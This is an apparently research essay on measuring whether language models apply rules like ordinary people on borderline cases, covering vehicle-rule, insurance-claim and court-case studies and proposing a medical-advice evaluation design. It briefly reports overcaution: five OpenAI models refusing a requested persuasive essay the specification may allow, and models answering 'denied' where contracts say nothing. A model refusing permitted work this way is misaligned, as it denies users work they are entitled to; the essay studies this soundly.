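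Philippov and colleagues found that merging categories can have a similar effect. One of their hard items is a newspaper quotation followed by "says Ray White". WordNet has separate senses for saying something aloud and stating it as an opinion, and the lexicographers disagreed about which was meant, partly because the text doesn't show whether White was speaking or writing. Merging the two senses removes this disagreement.

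With closely related senses merged in this way, all three lexicographers agreed on 63.1% of the reviewed items, up from 35.5%. The three leading models' accuracy on the hard items rose from 65–68% to about 87%. Some of that gain was automatic, because merging categories can turn a disagreement into agreement but never the reverse. The researchers measured the automatic gain by merging senses at random 1,000 times, in groups of the same sizes. Random merging raised the models' accuracy by 9 to 10 points on average, and the real merging raised it by 19 to 22. About half of the improvement therefore came from removing the particular distinctions that people and models found hard to draw.

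With the merged senses, models agreed with the lexicographers as well as the lexicographers agreed with each other (kappa 0.812 versus 0.805). The researchers had designed these merged senses themselves, but the models' accuracy also rose, to between 78% and 81%, with three sets of broader categories made by others. On those sets, the models did not perform significantly worse than the experts.

A developer cannot always merge categories. WordNet lists many senses for a common word, so merging two of them still leaves a useful choice. A ban on vehicles has only two outcomes, and merging them would abolish the rule. Broader categories can end an argument about whether a mobility scooter is more like a wheelchair or a moped, but the park keeper still has to know whether to let it in.

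## Evidence from the words of rules: vehicles and insurance cover

Few experiments have asked people and language models to apply the same rule term to both clear and doubtful cases. The closest match comes from Engel and McAdams, who asked GPT-3.5 about Tobia's 25 possible vehicles to find out whether a model could stand in for a survey when a court wants to know the ordinary meaning of a statute's words. They asked about each object 100 times and set the model's randomness so that the share of yes answers would reflect the probability it gave to yes. They preferred GPT-3.5 to the stronger GPT-4 because they feared that a more accurate model would nearly always give the most common answer, which would hide how closely people were divided.

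### A hundred answers about each object

When asked only whether each object was a vehicle, GPT-3.5 answered yes all 100 times for 11 objects and no all 100 times for three. The three were the zip line, the baby carrier and the crutches, the only objects that at least 90% of people rejected. The 11 included the truck, car, bus, automobile and ambulance, which more than 90% of people accepted. GPT-3.5 therefore matched the majority answer every time on eight of the nine clear objects. The ninth was the odd item "a vehicle", for which GPT-3.5 did not give the same answer all 100 times.

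The match was much worse on doubtful objects. GPT-3.5 answered yes more than 85% of the time for the wheelchair, the toy car and the drone, compared with 51%, 30% and 19% of people. Two groups of 73 people would typically differ by 5 to 7 points on objects like these by chance. GPT-3.5 differed from people by at least 34, 55 and 66 points, and a test using only the clear objects would not have revealed these gaps.

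The other six objects that GPT-3.5 always accepted were the golf cart, moped, helicopter, airplane, bicycle and decorated war truck. Most people accepted these too, so GPT-3.5 matched the majority verdict but not the spread of people's answers. It matched neither the majority verdict nor the spread on the toy car and the drone.

Engel and McAdams then tried three other ways of asking:

| What GPT-3.5 had to do | Result | p-value |
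|---|---|---|
| Say whether the object is a vehicle | Unanimous answers for 14 objects | 0.0054 |
| Define "vehicle", then classify the object | Unanimous yes for 12 objects | 0.0018 |
| Estimate the percentage of people who said yes | Averages near the middle for almost every object | 0.0019 |
| Choose a phrase for how many people said yes | Close for likely vehicles, too high for several unlikely ones | 0.2798 |

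The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the human and model percentages came from the same source, so a low p-value is evidence that the model differs from people. Asking for a definition first made the answers more extreme. Asking for a percentage made them less extreme, because individual estimates ranged from 0 to 100 and averaged near the middle, even for objects that almost everyone accepts.

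The last version, which offered seven phrases from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all", came closest. Engel and McAdams suggest that these phrases suit a language model better than numbers. The model still rated toy cars, drones and roller skates as vehicles much more often than people did, so the remaining errors were mostly on objects that most people don't consider vehicles. Engel and McAdams chose this version from the four because it did best on these 25 objects. It may not do as well on another word, since a method chosen this way will usually look somewhat better on the cases used to choose it than on others.

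### A test that does not match up the objects

All four p-values come from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which pools the 25 percentages on each side and is based on the point on the scale where the two lists differ most. For example, no human percentage is above 97%, but 11 of GPT-3.5's direct answers were at 100%. That gap of at least 11 objects out of 25 is enough to fail the test (p is about 0.015), whatever GPT-3.5 answered for the other 14. The truck and the bicycle contribute equally to this gap, although the difference between people and GPT-3.5 is trivial for the truck (97% and 100%) and much larger for the bicycle (67% and 100%).

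Two imaginary judges show how misleading this test can be. The first always gives the majority verdict on every object, so its percentages are all 0 or 100, and it fails with a p-value of about 0.0006. The second assigns the human percentages to the objects in reverse order, calling crutches a vehicle 97% of the time and a truck 5% of the time, and it passes with a p-value of 1. Yet the second judge differs from people by an average of 60 points per object, compared with 20 for the first.

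The test is also easy to pass with only 25 objects, because the largest gap has to reach 10 objects to be significant at the usual 5% level. GPT-3.5's best version had a gap of seven. Engel and McAdams acknowledge that failing to find a difference does not prove that the distributions are the same, and they advise sceptical legal users to check with other methods.

The same caution applies to a later simulation by Kruse, which used GPT-4o and reached a p-value of 0.915. With 25 objects on each side, that corresponds to a largest gap of only four objects. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), an article on using models to interpret contracts, cites Kruse's work as showing that models can replicate ordinary judgements quite accurately. The high p-value is good evidence that GPT-4o's percentages were spread out much as people's were, without GPT-3.5's cluster of answers at 100%. It doesn't show whether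 the two agreed on the wheelchair, because the reversed judge would have had an even higher p-value.

A fair test compares people's answers with the model's answers about the same object. For the wheelchair, 37 of 73 people answered yes, while GPT-3.5 answered yes in more than 85 of 100 runs. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Engel and McAdams have published the model's responses, so anyone can make this comparison for the other objects.

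Engel and McAdams also tested prompts that mentioned a rule against vehicles in the park. GPT-3.5 then became more cautious about almost every object. It gave many positive answers for mopeds and strollers but few for drones and wheelchairs. Engel and McAdams wonder whether its answers reflected an assumption that the rule was meant to protect visitors from harm, which would be a sensible reading. They compared these answers only with GPT-3.5's answers without the rule, and Tobia had asked people about the word alone. The experiment therefore shows that context changes the model's answers, but not whether it brings them closer to people's.

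### Insurance claims that looked clear to researchers

Insurance disputes supply the missing context, because the policy defines its terms and the claim describes what happened. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, wrote 46 groups of scenarios based on a large insurer's published materials. Each group had one version they expected most people to consider covered, one they expected most people to consider not covered, and a controversial one.

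In one group, Tom's policy covers "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In the covered version, a strong wind damages his roof. In the version that should not be covered, the same wind is blowing while Tom works on the roof, but he drops his toolbox because his phone rings. In the controversial version, the wind drives waves from a lake into the house. It is unclear whether this damage counts as "from" wind, since the wind caused it by way of the water.

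More than 1,300 people judged three scenarios each, one of each kind, which gave about 30 verdicts per scenario. When the researchers expected a yes, 89% of answers were yes, but when they expected a no, only 72% were no. The average claim in this second group therefore falls well short of the nine-in-ten standard for a clear case. Even the 72% may be slightly too high, because the researchers excluded 34 people who gave the unexpected answer to both of their supposedly clear scenarios.

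People may have been reluctant to turn a claimant away. An earlier study by Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson compared policies where a yes meant the claim was covered with policies where it meant the claim was excluded, and found no evidence of such a bias. But that study used only four main scenarios, and Waldon and colleagues found that people were less likely to give the expected answer when it was no. In a few groups of scenarios, including one about a water leak and one about identity theft, people answered all three versions in much the same way.

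Participants misjudged the level of agreement too. When asked how many of 100 others would give the same answer as they did, they guessed about 15 points too high on average on the controversial scenarios, an error psychologists call false consensus. Waldon and colleagues say it also affected their own design, since they had expected more agreement than they found. Anyone who writes a test for a model and decides alone which cases are clear is likely to make the same mistake. A model that fails one of these cases may be giving the same answer as a quarter of the public.

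They also asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to predict how much people would agree. It too overestimated agreement. Its predictions improved markedly after they gave it examples of people's answers, but remained unreliable.

### Fifteen models on the insurance claims

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) gave all 138 scenarios to 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They measured the probability that a model's first word would mean "covered", subtracted the probability that it would mean "not covered", and compared the difference with the share of people who said the claim was covered.

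Many of the smaller models were useless for this purpose. Three gave the same verdict on every scenario, and three more gave a single verdict on at least 92% of them. GPT-4 did best. With the plainest wording, its scores accounted for 60% of the variation in people's answers (R², equivalent to a correlation of about 0.77). A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 52%, and no other model passed 30%.

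GPT-4's scores also predicted the human majority correctly 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the human answers to choose the cut-off score for counting a claim as covered. The best cut-off was below zero, so some scenarios counted as covered even though GPT-4's scores were slightly on the "not covered" side. Without this adjustment, GPT-4 accepted 77 of the 138 claims, while the majority of people accepted 84, so GPT-4 seems to have been a little stricter than people.

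Purushothama and colleagues report these figures only for all 138 scenarios together, so we cannot tell from them whether agreement on clear cases predicts agreement on doubtful ones. An accuracy of 83% means about 23 errors. If all of them fell on the 46 controversial scenarios, GPT-4 matched the majority on half of those and on all of the others. If none did, it matched the majority on every controversial scenario and on 75% of the others. The correlation is also reported only for the full set, and it is probably lower among the controversial scenarios if people's answers to them are less spread out. The researchers have made their results public, so it should be possible to calculate both figures separately for clear and controversial scenarios. It would be best to sort the scenarios by how people answered, because the original labels were often wrong.

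Some of the errors may also come from the small samples of people surveyed. If 60% of the public would call a claim covered, a group of 30 has about a one-in-seven chance of leaning the other way. A model could then predict the public's view correctly and still be marked wrong.

This does not explain one error that the paper describes. Belinda's policy covers damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered her, presumably because paint is not water, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover.

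The prompt may partly explain the difference between people's answers and GPT-4's. People had to say whether the claim was covered under the policy, while GPT-4 had to answer "considering just how 'internal source' would be understood by ordinary speakers of English". A bathtub is plainly an internal source, so a model that took the instruction literally would have had good reason to ignore the paint. This slight difference in the question matters most when people base their decision on words other than those the researchers singled out.

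### Nine ways to ask whether a claim is covered

Purushothama and colleagues also changed the form of the question but kept its content. In some versions they reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", or offered two labelled options. In others they asked whether the claimant was not covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about cover.

GPT-4's agreement with people had an R² between 0.54 and 0.60 under six of the nine wordings, but between 0.07 and 0.24 under the other three. It gave the same verdict under all nine wordings on only five of the 138 scenarios, though on another 63 just one wording produced a different verdict.

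The most disruptive wordings included "do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered by the insurance". Purushothama and colleagues point out that people find this hard too. Nobody tested people on the nine wordings, and some of GPT-4's inconsistency may be the ordinary confusion that double negatives cause. Leaving out the four wordings that most often produced odd verdicts removes much of the inconsistency, but on the remaining five GPT-4 still changed its verdict at least once on 46 of the 138 scenarios, or a third of them.

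The legal scholar Jonathan Choi found similar instability. He had a model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes, and the answers varied considerably. *Generative Gap Filling* reasonably objects that Choi measured how widely the probabilities varied, when a court needs to know how often the verdict changes. If a model's probability of "covered" moves between 70% and 95%, the claimant wins every time, but a smaller movement between 45% and 55% can change the verdict. Purushothama and colleagues did count changed verdicts and found many, but they did not report whether the changes were concentrated in the controversial scenarios, as one would expect if wording matters most when a model is close to undecided.

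A model's verdict on a doubtful claim can change with the wording of the question. Even if the model agreed with people on every clear claim, a tester could not predict whether it would agree on a doubtful one without knowing the wording. A party to a lawsuit could exploit this by trying several wordings and showing the court only the one that helped.

### Disputes that reached a court

The insurance scenarios were invented, so they may not resemble the doubtful cases that people actually dispute. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, took 180 real court cases in which a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text, and asked 4,533 non-lawyers and 2,373 lawyers which reading was right. In a typical case, about three quarters of participants favoured the same reading. The court had chosen that reading in four out of five cases.

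That level of consensus is surprisingly high for cases that had gone to court. It is about the same as the 72% that Waldon and colleagues found for claims they had considered plainly not covered, although the comparison is loose because the tasks differed. Litigation, like researchers' intuitions, is therefore a poor guide to which cases divide ordinary readers.

According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople in 78% of Martínez's cases, and in 83% of those with a clear majority. This is one of the few results that separate clearer cases from the rest. If four fifths of the cases had a clear majority, GPT-4 must have matched the majority in about 58% of the others, or about 70% if three fifths did. A typical person's agreement with the majority would also be lower on those cases.

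The 83% is more worrying, since it means that GPT-4 departed from a clear majority in about one case in six. Martínez concludes that the leading models he tested predict consensus as well as human judges but no better, even after allowing for the possibility that a model had already seen the case. Purushothama and colleagues accept that their results are broadly compatible with his, but argue that judges should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time. Both positions are defensible. Martínez's comparison is the right one for deciding whether a model is worse than the tools courts already use, but it is little help to a developer who wants to know whether a model will apply a rule as its users would.

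### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. The closest test of a newer model is a 2026 study by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, who collected new human judgements on scenarios based on the insurance set and tested GPT-5. Purushothama and colleagues describe GPT-5 with extended reasoning as relatively robust to changes of wording, but say its correlation with human judgement was still lacking.

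This result separates two problems that the older models had at once. If a model's verdicts differ from people's because they shift with every rewording, asking several times and taking the most common answer should help. Repetition won't help a model whose verdicts are steady but still differ from people's. Such a model would have to learn from people's verdicts on doubtful cases, as InstructGPT did to some extent with only a few examples.

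Nobody appears to have published a comparison of late-2026 models with people on either Tobia's objects or the insurance scenarios. Those models are better than earlier ones at legal tasks with an answer key. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard for a large collection of legal reasoning tasks, Claude Fable 5 led in October 2026 with 88.56%, and the next two models were within 0.3 points of it. But a model can get better at finding the legally correct answer without answering more like ordinary people.

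It is also unclear whether reasoning reliably helps with doubtful terms. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were less accurate than models that reason less at judging whether clauses in German employment contracts were lawful. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, some of them reasoning models, on constitutional arguments. Fewer than 70% of the answers were right, and logically irrelevant features heavily influenced them. Neither study used lay judgements as its standard, so both provide evidence about the models' steadiness and accuracy, but only indirect evidence about their agreement with people.

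*A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested several models on insurance contracts, again without a human baseline. It asked them whether each of 58 scenarios was covered, denied or not addressed under each of 10 contracts. The models mostly agreed with each other on straightforward scenarios, and they split on 55 of the 580 combinations. Their most common departure from the answer key was to answer "denied" when the contract had no clause on the matter. This is close to the situation Hart described, in which the people who wrote a rule never considered the case. The same mistake with a park rule would be to treat everything the rule had not foreseen as forbidden.

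Two studies of what people consider reasonable come closer to the right comparison. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated experiments on negligence, consent and contracts with language models as subjects. The models usually responded to the same factors as laypeople and in the same direction, even where laypeople disagree with legal doctrine. But they often gave a factor more or less weight than people did, a difference that matters mainly in close cases. In judging negligence, for instance, they gave even more weight to social norms.

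*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 challenging questions about what is reasonable. It also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but on each question separately, so the test compared answers about the same thing. In addition, it estimated the chance that a randomly chosen model answer would be higher than a randomly chosen human one, which is 50% if neither side tends to answer higher. By this measure, models and people differed significantly on 19 of the 25 questions. The difference was extreme on only four of these, including one about the detention of immigrants, where the model's answer was higher in about 94% of pairs. The models also tended to favour governments and companies more than people did, and their answers varied less than people's, even on questions where the typical answers were close.

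## How to test agreement on borderline cases

None of the experiments on legal terms used a model's verdicts on clear cases to predict its verdicts on borderline ones and then checked the prediction. A study could do this with a rule such as "do not give individual medical advice".

Real rules look much like this one. OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule in it to provide information "without giving regulated advice". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also promises users of products such as ChatGPT easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Someone who asks whether chest pain can wait until morning needs that kind of information, but a direct answer could also count as medical advice.

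### Collecting requests

People and models would read the same requests and judge whether answering each one directly would break the rule. The requests should range from plainly harmless ("How do vaccines work?") to plainly forbidden ("Choose a drug and a dose for me"), with many in between. Real user messages are the best source, but some kinds of borderline request will be rare among them.

A language model can help to fill the gaps. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), researchers gave a model two versions of a policy and asked for short scenarios that comply with the first but violate the second. The medical rule has at least two plausible readings. It might forbid any answer that depends on details about the user, or it might forbid recommending a treatment. Four requests show where these readings differ:

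| Request | Forbidden if the rule is about personal details | Forbidden if the rule is about treatment |
|---|---|---|
| What usually causes a headache after a flight? | no | no |
| I'm 54, I take blood pressure tablets and my head has hurt since my flight. What could be causing it? | yes | no |
| How much ibuprofen can an adult take for a headache after a flight? | no | yes |
| I'm 54, I take blood pressure tablets and my head has hurt since my flight. How much ibuprofen can I take? | yes | yes |

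The first and last requests are the clear cases, and they cannot distinguish between the two readings. The first two requests differ from each other only in the personal details, and so do the last two. These pairs resemble Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, except that an edit may change some people's verdicts without reversing the majority. If the share of people who would forbid an answer rises by 40 percentage points when personal details are added, but a model's verdicts hardly change, the model is giving those details too little weight.

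The requests also have to test the whole rule. *BMMS* (2026), a study of how well models comply with their developers' specifications, warns against probes that drop a rule's qualifier. A tester who forgot the qualifier "individual" in this rule would mark a model down for explaining what ibuprofen does, which the rule allows.

### Looking for disagreement between models

A cheaper way to find borderline cases is to give several models the same requests and keep those on which they disagree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair, including versions in which the user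 clearly favoured one of them. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. Another model scored each response from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

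Zhang and colleagues then used three models to evaluate whether five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec. By the evaluators' majority vote, all five violated or may have violated the specification in 1.1% of random scenarios and 5.1% of scenarios on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. Within the second group, this rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. The researchers treat it as a sign of a fault in the specification when all five models fail, because five varied answers should usually include an acceptable one if the rules allow any.

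That argument is reasonable, but failures of every kind were more common where the models disagreed. At least one model failed in 82.1% of the high-disagreement scenarios, compared with 23.9% of the random ones. Among scenarios with any failure, all five models failed in about 6% of the high-disagreement scenarios and 5% of the random ones. Disagreement is therefore good evidence that some model will break a rule, but weaker evidence that the rule was impossible to follow.

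The evaluators often disagreed too, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42. One dispute was over a rule very close to the medical one, "Avoid regulated advice". A user asked how a bank decides whether to lend, and the model described a simplified example. One evaluator, o3, judged this to be financial advice without the necessary disclaimer, while Claude 4 Sonnet found it acceptable because it was educational. The choice of evaluator can change a result considerably. In *BMMS*, GPT-4o's violation rate on 40 probes was 22.5%, 35.0% or 42.5%, depending on which model judged its answers.

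Nobody asked a panel of people about Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, so the study doesn't show how many of the scenarios would divide people. Nakamura and colleagues' small check with specialists suggests that people often disagree about texts that divide models. But a search for disagreement among models will miss every case where the models agree with each other and people don't agree with them.

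Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers read the specification as requiring models to present any point of view, so the refusals may have violated it. A search for requests on which the models disagree would have missed this one, because all five refused.

### Errors that models share

Models can agree with each other far more than they agree with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared models' and people's choices of the better answer in 2,430 pairs of answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.445 between two models and 0.128 between a model and people.

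The dataset merges its annotators' labels, so it doesn't show how well two people agree. Noisy human answers could explain part of the gap. If people and models were judging the same quality with independent errors, and kappas behaved like correlations, the kappa between models and people (0.128) would be the geometric mean of the kappa between two models (0.445) and the kappa between two people. The kappa between two people would then have to be about 0.128²/0.445, or 0.04, which is barely better than chance, so noise alone is an unlikely explanation.

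A second dataset does include a human baseline. Three people and five models rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The average correlations were:

| What they rated | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer made things up | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
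| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two questions, models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but agreement between models and people was only 58% and 66% as high as agreement among people. On the third question, which had a checkable answer, it was 88% as high. Whether an answer counts as individual medical advice seems more like the first two questions than the third.

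Averaging several models improves their agreement with people, but the improvement has a limit. Mukherjee and colleagues report angles, whose cosines are correlations. On language quality, one model correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two people, and extrapolating to the average of an unlimited number of similar models gives about 0.40. A third person correlated at 0.43 with the same two-person average. A large panel of models might therefore be almost as good as one extra person, but it could not replace a panel of people.

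A majority vote among models is also a poor way to settle doubtful cases. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), models classified rules by whether an automated checker could verify that an AI agent had followed them. On 71 rules that divided the models, the majority was right 49.3% of the time. More detailed instructions reduced disagreement about the EU's AI Act, but according to the study, they did so partly by moving the models towards each other and away from the correct answer.

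A sensible compromise is to take half of the requests from those on which models disagree and choose the other half from the full range without looking at any model's answers. People would then decide which requests in either half are borderline. The second half would show how many borderline cases the search for disagreement had missed.

### Measuring consensus with a panel

If 30 people judge each request and the public is evenly split, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9 percentage points. If 90% of the public agree, it is 5.5 points. Thirty people are too few to distinguish 55% agreement from 65% on a single request, but they will almost never make a request that evenly divides the public look like a clear case. With only five people, one in 16 evenly divided requests would get a unanimous verdict by chance.

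To get a human baseline, the tester would recruit ten more people per request, then compare the model and each of these ten people with the majority verdict of the same 30. Otherwise the model might be compared with an easier target than people are, as in the comparison with 16 experts on business questions. On the checkable question in Mukherjee and colleagues' second dataset, models correlated at 0.42 with individual people but at 0.52 with the average of three. The human level was 0.47, so the models were below it on the fair comparison, with individuals, but would have appeared above it if the average had been used.

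With 600 requests and 40 people judging each, the study would need 24,000 verdicts, for example from 600 people who each judge 40 requests. That is a lot, since *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) describes test sets with 25,000 to 50,000 ratings as rare. In its simulations, comparing two models by their average distance from people's ratings required at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. The number may need to be higher when the same people judge many requests, because each person tends to be strict or lenient. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for these tendencies raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

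### When both answers seem reasonable

A yes-or-no question can hide the fact that people consider a case open. Suppose that on a panel of 100 people, 20 are sure that an answer breaks the rule, 20 are sure that it doesn't, and 60 think either verdict is reasonable. If those 60 must choose and all decide to be safe, 80% of the panel will say that the answer breaks the rule. If they all give the model the benefit of the doubt, only 20% will. The consensus level is 80% either way, although most of the panel thought the case was open.

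A person and a model may both accept the same two answers but choose differently when they can give only one, which makes them appear to disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. The usual method, which checks models against people's forced choices, selected models that performed up to 31% worse as judges than those selected by a method that let raters accept several answers.

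An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, includes a proof that forced choices alone cannot reveal how many people accept both answers. In its simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else the researchers varied. But one rating per item worked as well as three if raters could answer "maybe".

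The medical study could therefore ask for a verdict first and then ask whether the opposite verdict would also be reasonable. Answers to the second question will probably be noisy, given that Hampton and colleagues' students were no more consistent when they could say "maybe", but the share of a panel that accepts both verdicts should still be informative. Models should answer the second question too. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that when a model has to classify an indeterminate case, it makes a value judgement that then appears to follow from the rule.

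### Predicting verdicts from clear cases

Let p be the share of the 30 people who think that a direct answer would break the rule. A simple forecast for a particular language model is

P(model says the rule is broken) = Φ(a + bΦ⁻¹(p))

where Φ is the bell-curve function from the one-scale model and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The number a measures how strict the model is, and b measures how sharply its verdicts change as people's opinions change. When a is 0 and b is 1, the formula gives p itself, so the model would answer like a randomly chosen person. That is a useful baseline because it contains no information about the model.

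The tester would estimate a and b from requests with a consensus level of at least 90%, then use them to forecast the model's verdict on every borderline request. Item response models could do this in more detail. The difficulty is that the model may make too few errors on clear requests to estimate a and b well. Suppose that a is 0.6 and b is 2. The model then wrongly applies the rule to about one in 280 of the requests that 5% of people would forbid, so a test with 100 such requests has only a 30% chance of finding at least one error. Yet the model applies the rule to 54% of the requests that 40% of people would forbid, compared with 31% for a model with the same b and an a of 0.

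If the model makes no errors on the clear cases, the data do not determine a and b. The tester might learn a little more by asking each question ten times in different words. If every answer is still the same, the tester can't use the clear cases to forecast this particular model's agreement on borderline ones. Repeating the questions is worthwhile anyway, because Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that models' scores varied considerably from one run to the next.

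The tester should publish the estimates, the wording of the questions and the limits of each consensus band before running any model on the borderline requests. Otherwise the tester can too easily choose whatever works best afterwards, as Engel and McAdams did with their four prompts. The score would then be the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the actual verdict (counted as 1 or 0). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

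The forecast should beat both the randomly chosen person and a forecast that gives every model the same a and b. Models may be more consistent than people in general, so a forecast could beat the first baseline just by reflecting that. Only the second comparison shows whether a model's own record on clear cases improves the forecast.

### How many borderline cases

In the one-scale model, a language model with a ρ of 0.97 agrees with a person on 84% of cases close to the threshold, and one with a ρ of 0.90 agrees on 70%. If each language model judges a separate set of borderline cases, about 140 cases per model give a test at the usual 5% level an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If both judge the same cases and disagree with each other on only 20% of them, about 80 cases are enough.

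No practical number of clear cases would do the same. At a distance of 2 from the threshold, a tester would need almost 90,000 cases for an 80% chance of seeing the weaker model disagree with the person even once, and that disagreement could result from a careless mistake by the person.

The figure of 140 assumes that the tester knows which verdict most people would give. As with the insurance claims, if the public splits 60 to 40, a panel of 30 will favor the minority verdict about one time in seven. Those errors would reduce measured agreement from 84% and 70% to about 75% and 65%, and the tester would then need more than 300 cases per model. Larger panels would reduce that number. Two similar requests provide less information than two unrelated ones, so 70 pairs are not quite equivalent to 140 unrelated cases.

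### Reporting results by consensus band

A single overall figure would waste most of this work. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, compared Claude 3 Sonnet with people on natural language inference, the task that Nie and colleagues used. Five people had labelled each item. These are the results for one of the datasets:

| People who agreed | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha between the model's and people's majorities | Model matched the majority |
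|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |

Across all items, the model seemed to agree with people as well as people agreed with each other. When the items were grouped by how much people agreed, the model did much worse than people on the unanimous items and seemed to do better than people on the divided ones. Elangovan and colleagues found that even random answers can look good on divided items. If two people give different answers to a yes or no question, a coin flip will always match one of them.

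The researchers are right to warn about overall figures, but the human figures in the bands are not a fair baseline either. Alpha is 1.00 in the first row only because the researchers put the unanimous items there. Holding one person out gives a better estimate. The other four people agree on all of the unanimous items and on a fifth of the items where four agreed, those where the held-out person dissented. So when the other four agree, the held-out person sides with them 58/(58 + 5), or 92%, of the time. The model's 89% is only slightly worse. On another of the datasets, the same calculation gives 91% for a person, compared with 80% for the model, so the model was much worse on clear items there.

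The medical study would need to sort requests into at least three bands of consensus, for example 50–70%, 70–90% and 90–100%, with at least 140 requests in each. For each band, it should report how often the model and the ten extra people matched the majority of the other 30, and how far the model's estimate of the panel's split was from the actual split. This distance should be calculated separately for each request. Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure that pools all items with the same typical human rating, which is practical when each item has only three ratings. They acknowledge that it can miss an item that every person rates 1 and the model rates 4.

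Publishing every request and verdict would let others choose different bands. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* shows that this is feasible, with a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models in a common format.

### What each view predicts

If agreement carries over from clear to borderline cases, the published forecast should beat both baselines. The models should do about as well as the ten extra people in every band. Adding a personal detail or a question about treatment should change the models' verdicts about as much as it changes people's. The models' remaining disagreements with the panel should be scattered across different kinds of request.

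If rival rules give the same answers on clear cases, models with nearly identical scores on clear requests should differ widely on borderline ones. The spread would have to be wider than chance would produce. With 140 requests, models that all have a true agreement rate of 70% will mostly score between 62% and 78%. The disagreements should also depend on particular features of the cases. For example, one model might object to every personal detail and another to every mention of a dose, while both refuse to choose a drug and a dose for a particular user.

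If borderline cases have no single right answer, the ten extra people should also do little better than chance at matching the majority, and much of the panel should say that both verdicts are reasonable. A low score would then not be evidence of a fault in the model, although the model could still be good or bad at estimating how people divide. The tester could check this explanation by telling a new panel the purpose of the rule, such as preventing harm from a wrong dose. If people then converged on one verdict, the request did have a right answer, but it wasn't clear from the wording of the rule.

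A forecast might be accurate for cases where 80% of people agree but inaccurate where 55% do, so different bands of agreement could support different views. The study would also have to cover several rules, since leniency in one category only weakly predicted leniency in another among the students in Verheyen and Storms' study.
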